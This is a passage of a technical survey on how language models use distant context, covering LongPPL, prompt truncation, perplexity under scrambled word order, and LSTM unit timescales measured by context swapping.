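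*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) argues that perplexity can also favour less confident models, a problem that selecting targets doesn't solve. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 nine times out of ten and 0.0001 the tenth time, for an average loss of 0.93 nats. Another model always gives the right token 0.45 and a wrong token 0.55. It ranks the wrong token first every time, yet its loss is lower, at 0.80 nats. Reporting how often the right token ranks first, alongside the loss, would reveal this.

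### When a model selects its own targets

LongPPL stops working if the model under test also selects the targets. When Fang and colleagues tried this, seven of the nine models scored between 1.64 and 1.68, and the other two scored 1.75 and 1.92. When Qwen2-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, selected the targets, the scores ranged from 2.08 to 3.70. The selection rule keeps only tokens that the selecting model predicts well with the full context, so every model gets a good score on its own selection, even if it uses distant text for just three tokens in a book and is scored only on those.

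A related error is to select the targets with large gains and then report their average gain from the same measurements. Suppose distant text is useless to a model, and removing it moves the loss on each target up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 1 nat. About 2.3% of the targets would still show a gain of more than 2 nats, and the average gain among those targets would be 2.4 nats. Measuring the same targets with a second model would bring the average back to zero, provided its random changes were unrelated to the first model's.

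Using a separate selector largely avoids this problem, but the choice of selector also affects the result. With Qwen2-72B as the selector, Mistral-7B had a better LongPPL than Qwen2-7B (2.68 against 2.99), but Qwen2-7B did better when the selector was Mistral Large 2 (2.73 against 3.49). A ranking should therefore hold with at least two selectors from different developers. The selector must also use long contexts well, because it can't identify a dependency that it fails to use.

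Researchers can also select targets from the text alone, as Sun and colleagues did with words that last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier. This avoids circularity, but it can include many words that are easy to predict from nearby text. When Fang and colleagues scored only repeated phrases of three or more words, the correlation with LongBench was −0.41, far weaker than LongPPL's −0.96.

The double calculation is practical. Fang and colleagues moved the start of the short context forward in steps of 1,024 tokens, so one pass scored many targets, each with 4,096 to 5,119 tokens of context. With an 8-billion-parameter selector, the whole procedure took three to four times as long as calculating ordinary perplexity. Researchers can also save the selection and reuse it for every model they test.

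### The shortest context that gives the right word

Comparing two fixed context lengths shows whether a target depends on distant text, but not how much context it needs. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured this by lengthening the recent context until the model ranked the actual next token first and gave it a probability at least 0.2 higher than the runner-up. Their minimal context length is the shortest context that meets both conditions.

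One study tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B on six collections of English text, with about 10,000 positions in each. For documents of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, it gave the models the last 32 tokens before each position, then added 64 at a time. The last 96 tokens were enough for the prediction at 75 to 80% of the positions.

This figure covers only positions where the model was correct and confident with the full context. Vakilian and colleagues chose these positions to keep the models' own failures out of a measurement meant to describe language. But the filter selects for easy tokens, such as the ends of familiar phrases, which are the most likely to need little context. It also excludes any target whose probability distant text raises from 1% to 20% without making it the clear top prediction.

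The models received the full input with the older text masked from attention. This masking can disturb a transformer, but any disturbance here would probably make the required context look longer, so it doesn't undermine the finding that short contexts usually suffice.

A second version of the measure doesn't require the actual next token. It finds the shortest context whose predicted probabilities $p$ are close to the probabilities $q$ from the full context, using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

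$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_w p_w\ln\frac{p_w}{m_w}+\tfrac12\sum_w q_w\ln\frac{q_w}{m_w}},\qquad m=\frac{p+q}{2}.$$

With a tolerance of 0.2, most positions still needed only a short context, though the pattern was less extreme. With a tolerance of 0.1, many more positions needed a long one, and in the shorter documents a sizeable group needed nearly all the text. Getting the right word often takes much less context than reproducing the full set of probabilities, so researchers who call a context "sufficient" need to specify which of the two it is sufficient for.

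Researchers can use the same distance to select targets without knowing the next token. Vakilian and colleagues compared the model's predictions from the last 32 tokens with those from the full context, and labelled a position as long-context if the distance between them exceeded 0.6. Their method found 80 to 90% of the positions that a version of Fang and colleagues' rule had identified, and wrongly labelled fewer than 10% of the others.

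### Task scores and deleted answers

Task scores concentrate on the predictions that matter, because a question about a distant fact tests whether the model used that fact. But a test that shortens the prompt can delete the fact itself, and then it no longer measures the effect of length. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, measured how large this problem can be by shortening the same prompts in two ways. The usual method cut text from the middle regardless of content, while the other identified the text needed for the answer and removed only the rest.

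The main benchmark was BABILong, which consists of questions about simple statements scattered through the text of old books. The statements describe where people and objects are. Arjmandi used 240 questions, with up to 32,000 tokens of text, and kept 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of each prompt. The table gives the score with the full prompt and the change when only 25% remained.

| Model | Full prompt | Middle removed | Needed facts kept |
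|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 | −0.138 | +0.083 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.33 | −0.175 | +0.104 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | −0.433 | +0.008 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.92 | −0.613 | +0.017 |

When the shorter prompt kept the facts, it helped the two weaker models and made no significant difference to the stronger ones. Removing the middle of the prompt regardless of where the facts were hurt every model, and GPT-5.5 lost the most because it had been answering the most questions correctly. A reader who saw only the middle-removed column would mistake these losses for evidence that shorter prompts hurt every model and that the best model depends most on a long context.

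Cutting the middle left all the facts intact in only 0.8% of the prompts at 25% and 7.9% at 75%. These percentages overstate the damage somewhat, because a question usually depends on only a few of the facts. GPT-5.5 still scored 0.31 at 25%.

The two methods also didn't always remove the same amount of text. A quarter of the BABILong questions had no surrounding book text, so nothing could be removed without deleting facts, and these prompts presumably stayed at full length. The contrast between the methods doesn't depend on these questions. On the simplest questions with 32,000 tokens of text, Opus 4.7's score fell from 0.95 to 0.30 when the middle was removed, but only from 1.00 to 0.95 when the facts were kept.

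Other benchmarks gave similar results. In GraphWalks, a model is given a list of the connections in a network and has to find the points within a certain number of steps of a starting point. Cutting the middle lowered scores by 0.35 to 0.43, but no model's score changed significantly when the relevant connections were kept. In MRCR v2, a model has to reproduce a particular reply from a long conversation. Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 0.655 when the middle was cut, and still fell by 0.112 when the relevant exchange was kept. Arjmandi suggests that other parts of the conversation also helped, which would mean the definition of needed text was too narrow.

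As a control, Arjmandi used Oolong, a counting task in which every item contributes to the answer, and compared each response with the correct count for the items left after cutting. Neither blind cutting nor the other method changed the scores significantly.

Anyone running a context-perturbation test should check, for every prompt, whether the answer can still be worked out from the remaining context. This check is easy in synthetic tasks with known facts and much harder in ordinary documents, where the text needed for the answer may not be marked.

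### Stable averages and unstable answers

Adding irrelevant text removes nothing needed to answer a question, but averaging can still hide its effects. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) made ten passages of meaningless pseudo-words, each about 10,000 tokens long, and placed them one at a time before questions from four benchmarks, using up to 500 questions from each. Each model answered every question 20 times without a passage and 20 times with one, twice for each passage.

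For question $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the accuracy with the pseudo-words minus the accuracy without them. The average of $\Delta_i$ is the usual benchmark result, in which gains and losses cancel. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the instability, which is the average size of the change in either direction:

$$\text{instability}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|.$$

They separately averaged the drop in accuracy over the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Below, accuracy is given in percent and changes in percentage points.

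| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without pseudo-words | Average change | Instability | Average drop in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3, SimpleQA | 28.7 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

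GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, didn't change. But its accuracy fell by nearly 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, and gains on other questions offset the loss. The pseudo-words did change some averages, raising Gemini's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by 8.5 points.

Random variation inflates both measures of instability. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, the accuracy of two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, even when nothing has changed. Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing both sets from the answers given without pseudo-words, and subtracted it from the results. Using the same answers to choose the worst tenth of questions and to measure their drop is circular, in the same way as selecting targets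 by their gain. They therefore ran a second analysis that used some answers to choose the questions and others to measure the drop.

Separating the answers made a large difference to another of their results. A model's uncertainty about a question seemed to strongly predict how much its accuracy would change when they calculated both from the same answers. With separate answers, the correlation was only 0.21. Uncertainty also gave almost no indication of whether accuracy would rise or fall.

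The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so removing a fixed list of fragile questions from the benchmark wouldn't solve the problem. Even ten tokens of pseudo-words had some effect, mostly on different questions from those affected by 10,000 tokens. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and its drop on the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4.

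This sensitivity to text with no useful content could also let some targets pass a selection rule like LongPPL's by accident. An experimenter can estimate how many by replacing the distant text with unrelated text of the same length, applying the rule again and counting the targets that still pass. If 1.4% of targets passed with the real text and 0.5% with unrelated text, about a third of the selected targets might not depend on the content of the distant text.

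## How far word order matters in large transformers

In the 2018 LSTM, shuffling words more than 50 tokens back didn't affect the predictions. In July 2026, Barenholtz examined how far back word order matters in two much larger transformers, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The test texts were 449 documents in ten collections: English novels, BBC news, spontaneous English conversation, TED talks in five languages, and literary prose in Japanese and Finnish. The main results come from Llama, with Mistral as a check on some of the collections.

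### Measuring the value of order

For each 30-token target, Barenholtz revealed the preceding $c$ tokens, with $c$ rising from 0 to 1 and then doubling up to 1,024. At each length the model scored the target twice, once with the context in its original order and once with all $c$ tokens scrambled. If $\text{PPL}(c)$ is the target's perplexity with $c$ tokens of context, the gain per added token at step $i$ is

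$$m_i=\frac{\text{PPL}(c_{i-1})-\text{PPL}(c_i)}{c_i-c_{i-1}}.$$

The value of order at distance $d$ is the gain with intact context minus the gain with scrambled context:

$$P(d)=m_i^{\text{intact}}-m_i^{\text{scrambled}},\qquad d=\sqrt{c_{i-1}c_i}.$$

Suppose that extending the context from 256 to 512 tokens lowers the perplexity from 14.0 to 13.5 when the text is intact, and from 22.0 to 21.8 when it is scrambled. The drop is 0.3 points larger for the intact text, so $P(362)$ is 0.3/256, or about 0.0012 points per token. $P(d)$ is therefore the rate at which the perplexity gap between scrambled and intact text widens as the context grows, in this case from 8.0 to 8.3 points.

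### A decline close to 1/d

In every collection, $P(d)$ stayed positive through the last band (513 to 1,024 tokens back). It fell roughly as a power law, $P(d)\propto d^{-\alpha}$, with an average exponent of 1.04. Barenholtz computed the intervals by resampling whole documents. The last column is calculated from the exponent and compares the total value of word order 100 to 1,000 tokens back with the total 10 to 100 tokens back.

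| Collection | Documents | Exponent (95% interval) | Far band ÷ near band |
|---|---|---|---|
| English fiction | 60 | 1.05 (0.90–1.33) | 0.89 |
| English news | 60 | 1.16 (0.98–1.37) | 0.69 |
| English conversation | 26 | 1.20 (0.82–1.53) | 0.63 |
| TED, English | 60 | 0.97 (0.87–1.11) | 1.07 |
| TED, German | 60 | 1.03 (0.93–1.16) | 0.93 |
| TED, French | 31 | 1.31 (1.02–1.57) | 0.49 |
| TED, Turkish | 12 | 0.75 (0.37–1.02) | 1.78 |
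| TED, Russian | 60 | 1.02 (0.94–1.13) | 0.95 |
| Japanese prose | 42 | 0.98 (0.84–1.15) | 1.05 |
| Finnish prose | 38 | 0.93 (0.77–1.07) | 1.17 |

To get the total for a band, add up $P(d)$ over its tokens. For an exponent of exactly 1, the sum from $a$ to $b$ is proportional to $\ln(b/a)$, which is the same for 10 to 100 as for 100 to 1,000. The far band has ten times as many tokens, and each is worth a tenth as much on average. For other exponents, the ratio of the far band to the near one is

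$$\frac{\int_{100}^{1000}x^{-\alpha}\,dx}{\int_{10}^{100}x^{-\alpha}\,dx}=10^{\,1-\alpha}.$$

An exponent of 1.04 gives a ratio of 0.91, so the far band supplies about 48% of the two bands' combined value. When Barenholtz repeated the analysis in nats, the average exponent rose to 1.18, which lowers the ratio to 0.66 and the far band's share to 40%. The 40% figure is safer because losses in nats are additive, unlike perplexities.

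Barenholtz extends the idea of equal shares to the nearest ten tokens, but the data don't support this. The fits exclude distances below 10, and adding just the next shorter distance lowers the average exponent to 0.89.

Each fit uses seven points, from 11 to 724 tokens. A power law was the best of five candidate curves in eight of the ten collections. In Japanese prose and English conversation, the value of order fell somewhat faster at long distances than a power law predicts. An exponential decline, which a memory with a fixed span might produce, fitted worse in all ten, though only slightly in English conversation.

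Some of the variation between collections is noise from the scrambling. Averaging over 20 scrambles instead of using one moved the French exponent from 1.43 to 1.16 in a smaller sample, and the Turkish one from 0.75 to 0.90.

The measurements stop at 1,024 tokens, so they could not reveal a cutoff at 3,000 tokens, for example. Small differences in the exponent also make a large difference to what the power law predicts beyond the measured range. If the power law continued forever, the share of the value of word order beyond 10 tokens that came from beyond 1,000 tokens would be 83% with an exponent of 1.04, but 44% with an exponent of 1.18. With an exponent of 1 or less, the total value would be infinite, which is impossible, so in collections with such exponents the curve must eventually fall faster than the power law.

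### Random tokens, DNA and proteins

Barenholtz ran a control on tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Raw perplexity followed an apparent power law with a slope of about −1.27 for Llama and −1.34 for Mistral, comparable to the slope on real text. $P(d)$ stayed near zero on these sequences and on random tokens drawn with the frequencies of real text.

This control doesn't test for a reaction to unfamiliar input, though, because scrambling makes English much less familiar but leaves random tokens as unfamiliar as before.

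Barenholtz also ran the procedure on biological sequences, using models trained on them. For human chromosome 21 and the model HyenaDNA, $P(d)$ was about a hundred times smaller than for language and rose and fell irregularly with distance. For proteins and two sizes of the model ProGen2, distant order helped, but a power law described the decline poorly. It explained 62% of the variance for the small model (exponent 1.07) and 36% for the large one (exponent 0.74), compared with a median of 96% for language.

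These results show that the procedure doesn't produce a clean 1/d curve from every structured sequence, but they are weaker evidence for Barenholtz's further claim that the curve is distinctive of human language. DNA has four letters, so uniform guessing gives a perplexity of 4, and differences in perplexity are bound to be small. The protein models had perplexities of 15.1 and 15.7, compared with 20 for uniform guessing among the 20 amino acids, so they had learned fairly little about what comes next. The protein fits also used about 28 narrow distance bands instead of seven wide ones, which probably made the points noisier and the fit worse.

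### Sentence order and intact sentences

"Order" in $P(d)$ covers both the order of sentences and the order of words within them. Barenholtz separated the two in eight of the collections by adding contexts that shuffled or reversed the sentences but kept the words within each sentence in their original order.

| Comparison | What is lost | Slope of the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Intact and sentences reversed | Direction of the text | −1.44 |
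| Intact and sentences shuffled | Sequence of sentences | −1.26 |
| Sentences shuffled and all tokens scrambled | Sentences as units | −0.78 |

The order of sentences mattered mainly within 100 tokens. Beyond that, shuffling or reversing them had almost no effect. Barenholtz fitted the slopes only to distances where the effect was positive, so the slopes probably understate how quickly it disappears.

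The benefit of keeping sentences in one piece extended much further back. With a slope of −0.78, the 100 to 1,000 token band would contribute about 1.7 times as much as the 10 to 100 token band. Barenholtz calls this benefit "sentence content", but the scrambled version contains exactly the same tokens, no longer arranged into sentences or, in some cases, whole words.

In a different test, Barenholtz removed one earlier sentence at a time from 40 English documents. Removing a sentence within the last 32 tokens made the prediction worse about 90% of the time, compared with 55 to 60% for sentences more than 500 tokens back. If distant sentences were useless and removing them raised or lowered perplexity at random, the figure would be 50%, so a typical distant sentence helps only slightly. After adjusting for distance, Barenholtz found that no position in the text stood out, except that the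 first two sentences in fiction, which often introduce the characters, gave a small extra benefit.

### Scrambling only the distant text

The scrambled baseline for $P(d)$ scrambles recent words along with distant ones, which affects the comparison with 2018. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) describes this problem in GPT-2, where shuffling a long span often moves the recent words, which are the most useful, far back. Lengthening the span can therefore make the baseline worse even for a model that ignores distant order.

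Scrambling a longer span moves recent words farther from the prediction, and this alone could produce a 1/d curve. Suppose that word order beyond 50 tokens is useless to a model, and that perplexity rises by the same number of points each time a recent word's distance doubles. Doubling the scrambled span roughly doubles the average distance of the recent words, so the perplexity gap between scrambled and intact text widens by a fixed amount. The number of added tokens doubles at each step, so the widening per added token falls as 1/d.

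Moving recent words farther back is unlikely to explain the whole effect of scrambling tokens. Shuffling sentences moves those words just as far, yet its effect barely grew beyond 100 tokens. But scrambling tokens also separates the words within a recent sentence, and scatters them more widely as the span grows, so some of the effect at long spans could still come from damage to the recent text.

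Barenholtz ran a further test that avoids the problem by scrambling only one band of text, such as the tokens 257 to 512 back, and leaving all the nearer text in place. The test used 20 scrambles for each target and band. In the eight collections where Barenholtz compared the results with $P(d)$, scrambling made predictions worse at every distance, but the effect fell faster than $P(d)$, with a slope of about −1.3 and a further downward curve at long range. At that slope, each tenfold band contributes half as much as the one before it, and the curve reduces the far band's contribution further.

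Barenholtz concludes that the slow 1/d decline comes from distant text "as part of the ordered whole" and not from its internal arrangement. A simpler reading is that the effect of distant order depends on whether the recent sentences are intact. If they are, they already supply much of what the model needs, and the arrangement of a distant passage adds little, whereas losing intact text farther back does more harm when the recent sentences are broken up too. The single-band result is therefore the relevant one for whether a model reading ordinary text depends on distant order.

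That result is also the closest match to the 2018 experiment by Khandelwal and colleagues, which likewise left the nearest words unchanged. It supports their finding that order matters mostly in recent text, and that sentence order matters little beyond the last few sentences. But it revises the idea of a boundary, because in these transformers the value of order declines gradually and some remains several hundred tokens back.

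The LSTM may not have had a sharp boundary either. If the effect per scrambled token fell with distance at a log-log slope of −1.3, scrambling 20 tokens at a distance of 300 would have about 3% of the effect of scrambling 20 at a distance of 20. An effect that small could easily look like zero on a plot. Running the single-band test with enough targets on an LSTM would show whether the transformers differ from it or the newer measurement is more sensitive.

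Unfamiliar input remains a problem for both of Barenholtz's tests, and *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* suggests that it is a serious one. GPT-2's predictions deteriorated quickly when it read the previous words in random order. But when the method inferred their order, the unordered words held almost as much information as the original sequence. Much of the damage from shuffling may therefore come from the model's difficulty with shuffled text rather than from a loss of information.

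O'Connor and Andreas give the best reason to think that some of the long-range effect is real. Their retrained models, which did not face unfamiliar input, showed the same division between sentence order and intact sentences that Barenholtz found. However, the total benefit of distant text was only about 0.04 nats, so distant order can matter and still help very little on average.

### Loss against context length

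Researchers plotted predictability against the length of intact context long before transformers. Scheibner and colleagues recount that in 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English texts, and thought the benefit of more context levelled off at about 100 characters. Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that the same data fitted a decline proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of characters, with no plateau.

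*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that a transformer's loss on a token fell as a power of the token's position in the input, up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. LSTMs with the same number of parameters predicted early tokens as well as transformers did, but predicted later ones less well. The paper left open whether the power law came from correlations in language or from something general about the models and their training. Barenholtz's random tokens produced a similar curve without any correlations to learn, which shows that the second explanation is possible.

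Tests on intact text also can't separate the benefit of distant words from the benefit of their order. Scheibner and colleagues, whose four models were still improving at about 10,000 characters, consider an explanation that needs no direct link between distant words. A text might draw its words from a "bag" determined by its subject and style, and the loss would fall as reading more of the text identified the bag more precisely. They note that the words in any one bag would have to be very predictable, at less than half a bit per character, because the loss curve has no plateau. If the bag held phrases or sentences instead of single words, this explanation would fit Barenholtz's results well, since intact distant sentences would help and their order wouldn't matter.

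Grammar could also produce a falling curve. In *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, De Giuli (2026) derived how predictability depends on context length in sequences generated by random grammars, in which phrases contain smaller phrases.

The improvement is uneven across tokens. Scheibner and colleagues found that, as the context grew, the model became almost certain about an increasing share of next tokens. This shift lowered average uncertainty about as much as the gradual improvement on all the other tokens did.

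Shi and colleagues describe the loss of well-trained models on web text with the formula

$$\text{loss}(n)\approx C_0+\frac{C}{n^{\gamma}},$$

where $n$ is the context length and $C_0$, $C$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. The gain from one more token then falls as $1/n^{1+\gamma}$. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured $\gamma$ as 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and 0.265 for Wikipedia. The gain per token therefore fell with exponents of about 1.33 and 1.27, somewhat faster than the 1.18 that Barenholtz found for order alone. The ranges hardly overlap, however. The TinyStories figure comes from contexts of 1 to 16 tokens and the Wikipedia figure from only three points.

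### Would other models give the same curve?

Both of Barenholtz's models are transformers of nearly the same size, so their agreement can't show that the curve is independent of architecture or scale. *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) also found that the change in a model's prediction from one more token of context fell roughly as a power law, but distant tokens mattered less to larger models than to smaller ones. This is a reason to doubt that the curve is independent of scale. The paper suggests that larger models can get more out of a short context.

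Cagnetta and colleagues found that, with more training data, the loss curves of several transformers, the state-space model Mamba and infini-gram (which counts matching passages in its training text) approached a common limit. This suggests that the limiting curve depends on the text rather than the model. But the result holds only over a few tens of tokens, and the curves measure the total value of context without isolating the value of word order.

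Architectures do differ at much greater lengths. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters, adapted each to context lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and tested them on books. Models that combined an 8,000-token sliding window with Mamba 2 or Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent design, performed worse relative to full attention as the context grew. Barenholtz's test could therefore give a steeper curve for such a model at distances where its memory starts to fail, even on the same text.

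The amount of training also affects how far back a model uses text. Scheibner and colleagues followed a 1.7-billion-parameter model through its training and found that predictions from short contexts quickly approached their final quality, while predictions from long contexts kept improving. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports the same pattern.

Cagnetta and colleagues offer an explanation. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, and a model can't learn a link that is too weak to stand out from chance in its training text. If the strength of the link falls as $n^{-\beta}$ and the noise in a text of $T$ tokens is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the greatest usable distance is the one at which they are equal:

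$$n^{-\beta}\sim T^{-1/2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\sim T^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

The measured value of $\beta$ is 0.88 for TinyStories and 0.94 for Wikipedia. At these values, ten times as much training text would extend the usable distance by a factor of about 3.7 for TinyStories and 3.4 for Wikipedia. The 2018 LSTMs were trained on one or two million tokens and Llama 3.1 on trillions, so their different responses to shuffling may be due as much to training data as to architecture. The theory has passed tests only at short distances, so extrapolating it to Llama would be risky.

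### Beyond 1,024 tokens

Longer loss curves exist, but they can rise simply because the inputs are longer than those used in training. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) trained models on inputs of 4,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. An ordinary transformer's loss on books was 5.04 nats at positions 16,000 to 32,000 tokens into the input, far worse than at shorter distances. After further training on inputs of 32,000 tokens, the loss beyond 4,000 tokens was flat or falling, so the earlier rise came from the unfamiliar length, not the text. Extending Barenholtz's test would therefore require models trained at the distances in question.

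A model can also have a low loss at long range without keeping the details of the distant text. In the same paper, a modified architecture had a loss about 0.044 nats lower than the ordinary transformer's everywhere beyond 4,000 tokens, but it was worse at finding a hidden passkey in inputs of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Tandon and colleagues report a more extreme contrast for their method, which continues to train the model on the text it is reading. At 128,000 tokens, it had a lower loss than full attention at every position, but it found a passkey in only 6% of trials, while full attention found it in 99%.

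## Measuring how far back a single unit responds

To find which parts of a network carry information from distant text, an experimenter alters the earlier text and compares each unit's activations with and without the change. The loss can't identify these parts because it only measures whether the whole model predicts better with distant text. In context swapping, the experimenter replaces all the text before a chosen point and measures how long the effect on a unit lasts. In word swapping, the experimenter changes a single word and records the effect at every later position.

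### Swapping the context

Context swapping comes from brain research. In 2020, Chien and Honey gave two groups of people the same passage of a story after different earlier passages, and measured how long each brain region took to start responding alike in both groups. Higher-level regions took longer than sensory ones. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (Chien, Zhang and Honey, 2020) applied the same idea to LSTMs.

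They trained their main network, which has two layers of 650 units, on Wikipedia. They tested it on 77 long sentences from an English translation of *Anna Karenina*, each with ", and" in the middle. The words before ", and" were the context, and the words after it were the shared segment, which was always longer than 25 words. They ran the network on each shared segment after its true context and after each of 30 random contexts of more than ten words from elsewhere in the novel. This takes only 77 × 31 = 2,387 short passes, and each pass gives the activations of every unit.

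Suppose the shared segment begins "the crew began to repair the mast". In one run it follows "The storm had passed by morning", and in another it follows "Her brother had sold the house". From "the crew" onward, the input is the same in both runs, so any difference in a unit's activation must come from the earlier words. The measurement for unit $i$, at position $t$ of the shared segment, is the average absolute difference over $M$ pairs of runs:

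$$D_i(t)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big|a_{i,m}^{\text{true}}(t)-a_{i,m}^{\text{random}}(t)\big|.$$

If a unit responds only to the current word, $D_i$ drops almost at once. If it retains information about the context, $D_i$ falls slowly.

### Turning the curve into a timescale

Chien and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each unit's differences:

$$Y(x)=\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(x-x_0)}}+d.$$

Here $x$ counts words from the start of the shared segment, $L$ is the height of the drop, $x_0$ is its midpoint, $k$ is its steepness (negative for a falling curve) and $d$ is the difference that remains at the end. They defined the unit's timescale as the time the curve takes to fall to half its maximum, rounded up to a whole word. Their formula is

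$$\text{timescale}=\left\lceil Y^{-1}\!\left(\frac{Y(0)-Y(24)}{2}\right)\right\rceil.$$

This formula sets the threshold at half the size of the drop, which is the halfway level only if the difference ends at zero. For example, an invented unit with $L=0.4$, $k=-0.5$, $x_0=6$ and $d=0.15$ has a curve that starts at 0.53 and ends at 0.15. The curve reaches its halfway level, 0.34, after 6.2 words, which gives a timescale of 7. The printed formula instead sets the threshold at 0.19, which gives a timescale of 11. With $d=0.2$, the curve never falls to the threshold, so the formula gives no timescale. Using $(Y(0)+Y(24))/2$ as the threshold avoids the problem. Reporting $d$ separately also helps, because a large $d$ means that part of the context's effect remained at the end of the test.

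Chien and colleagues analysed 635 of the 650 units in the upper layer. They excluded one unit because the curve did not fit it, and 14 because they either showed no difference before the shared segment or showed a growing difference once the segment began.

### Most units converge within three words

About 70% of the 635 units had timescales under 3 words, and only about 13%, or roughly 80 units, had timescales over 7 words. Some of the slowest units still differed considerably after more than 20 shared words. The lower layer converged faster than the upper one.

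A second LSTM, which predicts one character at a time, had a similar distribution. Over 63% of its 1,012 analysed units had timescales under 3 characters, fewer than 15% had timescales over 10, and the longest timescale was 50 characters.

These timescales measure something different from the roughly 200 tokens that the 2018 LSTM used, so the two figures need not match. A half-maximum rule gives the time at which half the effect has gone, and the other half can fade much more slowly. Information can also persist as a slight change in many units, none of which has a long timescale on its own. And because the rule compares each unit with its own starting value, a unit that the context barely changes can have a longer timescale than one that it changes a great deal.

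The timescale is also an average over sentences that may not require the unit to retain anything. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues disabled the units of the same network one at a time and found two that it needs to match a verb to a distant singular or plural subject. Context swapping gave both of these "number units" a timescale of only about 3 words, which placed them 129th of 635. One likely reason is that the sentences were split at ", and", where the new clause often has a new subject and the number of the old one no longer matters. Splitting sentences between a subject and its verb would test these units more fairly. A "syntax unit", whose activation follows the depth of the sentence's grammatical structure, had a timescale of about 7 words and ranked 64th.

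### Other texts, other splits and the full stop

The timescales were fairly stable. When Chien and colleagues repeated the test on 500 Wikipedia sentences, the new timescales correlated at 0.82 with those from the novel. Splitting the sentences after the fifteenth word instead of at ", and" gave timescales that correlated at 0.83 with those from the original split, although a few units changed considerably. At correlations of this size, two sets of timescales share about two thirds of their variation between units, so the method separates slow units from fast ones more reliably than it measures any one unit's exact timescale.

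The timescales changed far more when the replaced context ended in a full stop. Chien and colleagues took 100 pairs of consecutive sentences from the novel and replaced the first sentence of each pair. Most units then had timescales near zero, which suggests that the network largely resets its memory at the start of a sentence.

This reset may not be typical of LSTMs. Chien and colleagues used the novel for this test because the Wikipedia test set consists of unrelated sentences. If the network's training text also consisted of unrelated sentences, carrying information past a full stop would never have improved its predictions. The 2018 LSTM was trained on continuous articles, and text from several sentences back improved its predictions. Running the full-stop test on that network would show whether the reset depends on the training text.

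Chien and colleagues also shuffled the true context instead of replacing it. Most units had similar timescales under both changes, but almost all the slow units had longer timescales when coherent text from elsewhere replaced the context. Chien and colleagues conclude that these units need a coherent sequence of words to retain information for long. Another explanation is that the slow units lose information about word order sooner than information about which words occurred. A shuffled context contains the same words as the original, so the two runs would become similar once the effect of order faded, whereas replacing the context changes the words too. This would agree with the 2018 finding that distant words mattered but their order did not. Using shuffled text from elsewhere as the replacement would help decide between the two explanations, since it changes the words without adding a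 coherent sequence.

### Controllers and integrators

An LSTM unit can influence what other units retain, because its output helps to set their input and forget gates. Chien and colleagues examined these connections and found that slower units tended to have more strong connections, with a correlation of 0.31. The syntax unit had more than any other unit.

They then picked out two small groups of units. The "controllers" have medium to long timescales and are densely connected to one another. Each has at least five links within the group, counting only the network's 258 strongest connections. The "integrators" have the longest timescales in the network, but their outgoing connections resemble those of an average unit.

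To test whether either group affects predictions, Chien and colleagues disabled 9 controllers or 10 integrators and measured the change in the probability of the correct word. Using 100 stretches of 1,000 words, they compared this change with the effect of disabling the same number of random units in the same layer. The table gives the difference between the two effects in standard deviations.

| Disabled units | All words | Last word of each sentence |
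|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 4.85 more harmful | 0.67 less harmful |
| Integrators | 2.50 less harmful | 0.34 more harmful |

Overall, the network depended less on the integrators than on random units, even though the integrators responded to the most distant text. The integrators mattered slightly more than random units only for the last word of a sentence, where the most context from that sentence is available. The evidence for this exception is weak, because its p-value was 0.017 and a standard correction for four comparisons would require 0.0125. Chien and colleagues also call the analysis preliminary.

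The ablation also does not show why the integrators matter at the end of a sentence. They might supply information from its beginning or do something else useful at that point. Repeating the ablation with true and random contexts would distinguish between these possibilities.

The shortage of slow units appears to be more general than the pattern of connections. Chien and colleagues trained a smaller LSTM with 100 units per layer and a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, a simpler relative of the LSTM. Both had only a few slow units, but their slow units did not have more strong connections than other units. The GRU network had even fewer slow units partway through training, so at least some of them develop as the network learns.

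### Swapping one word

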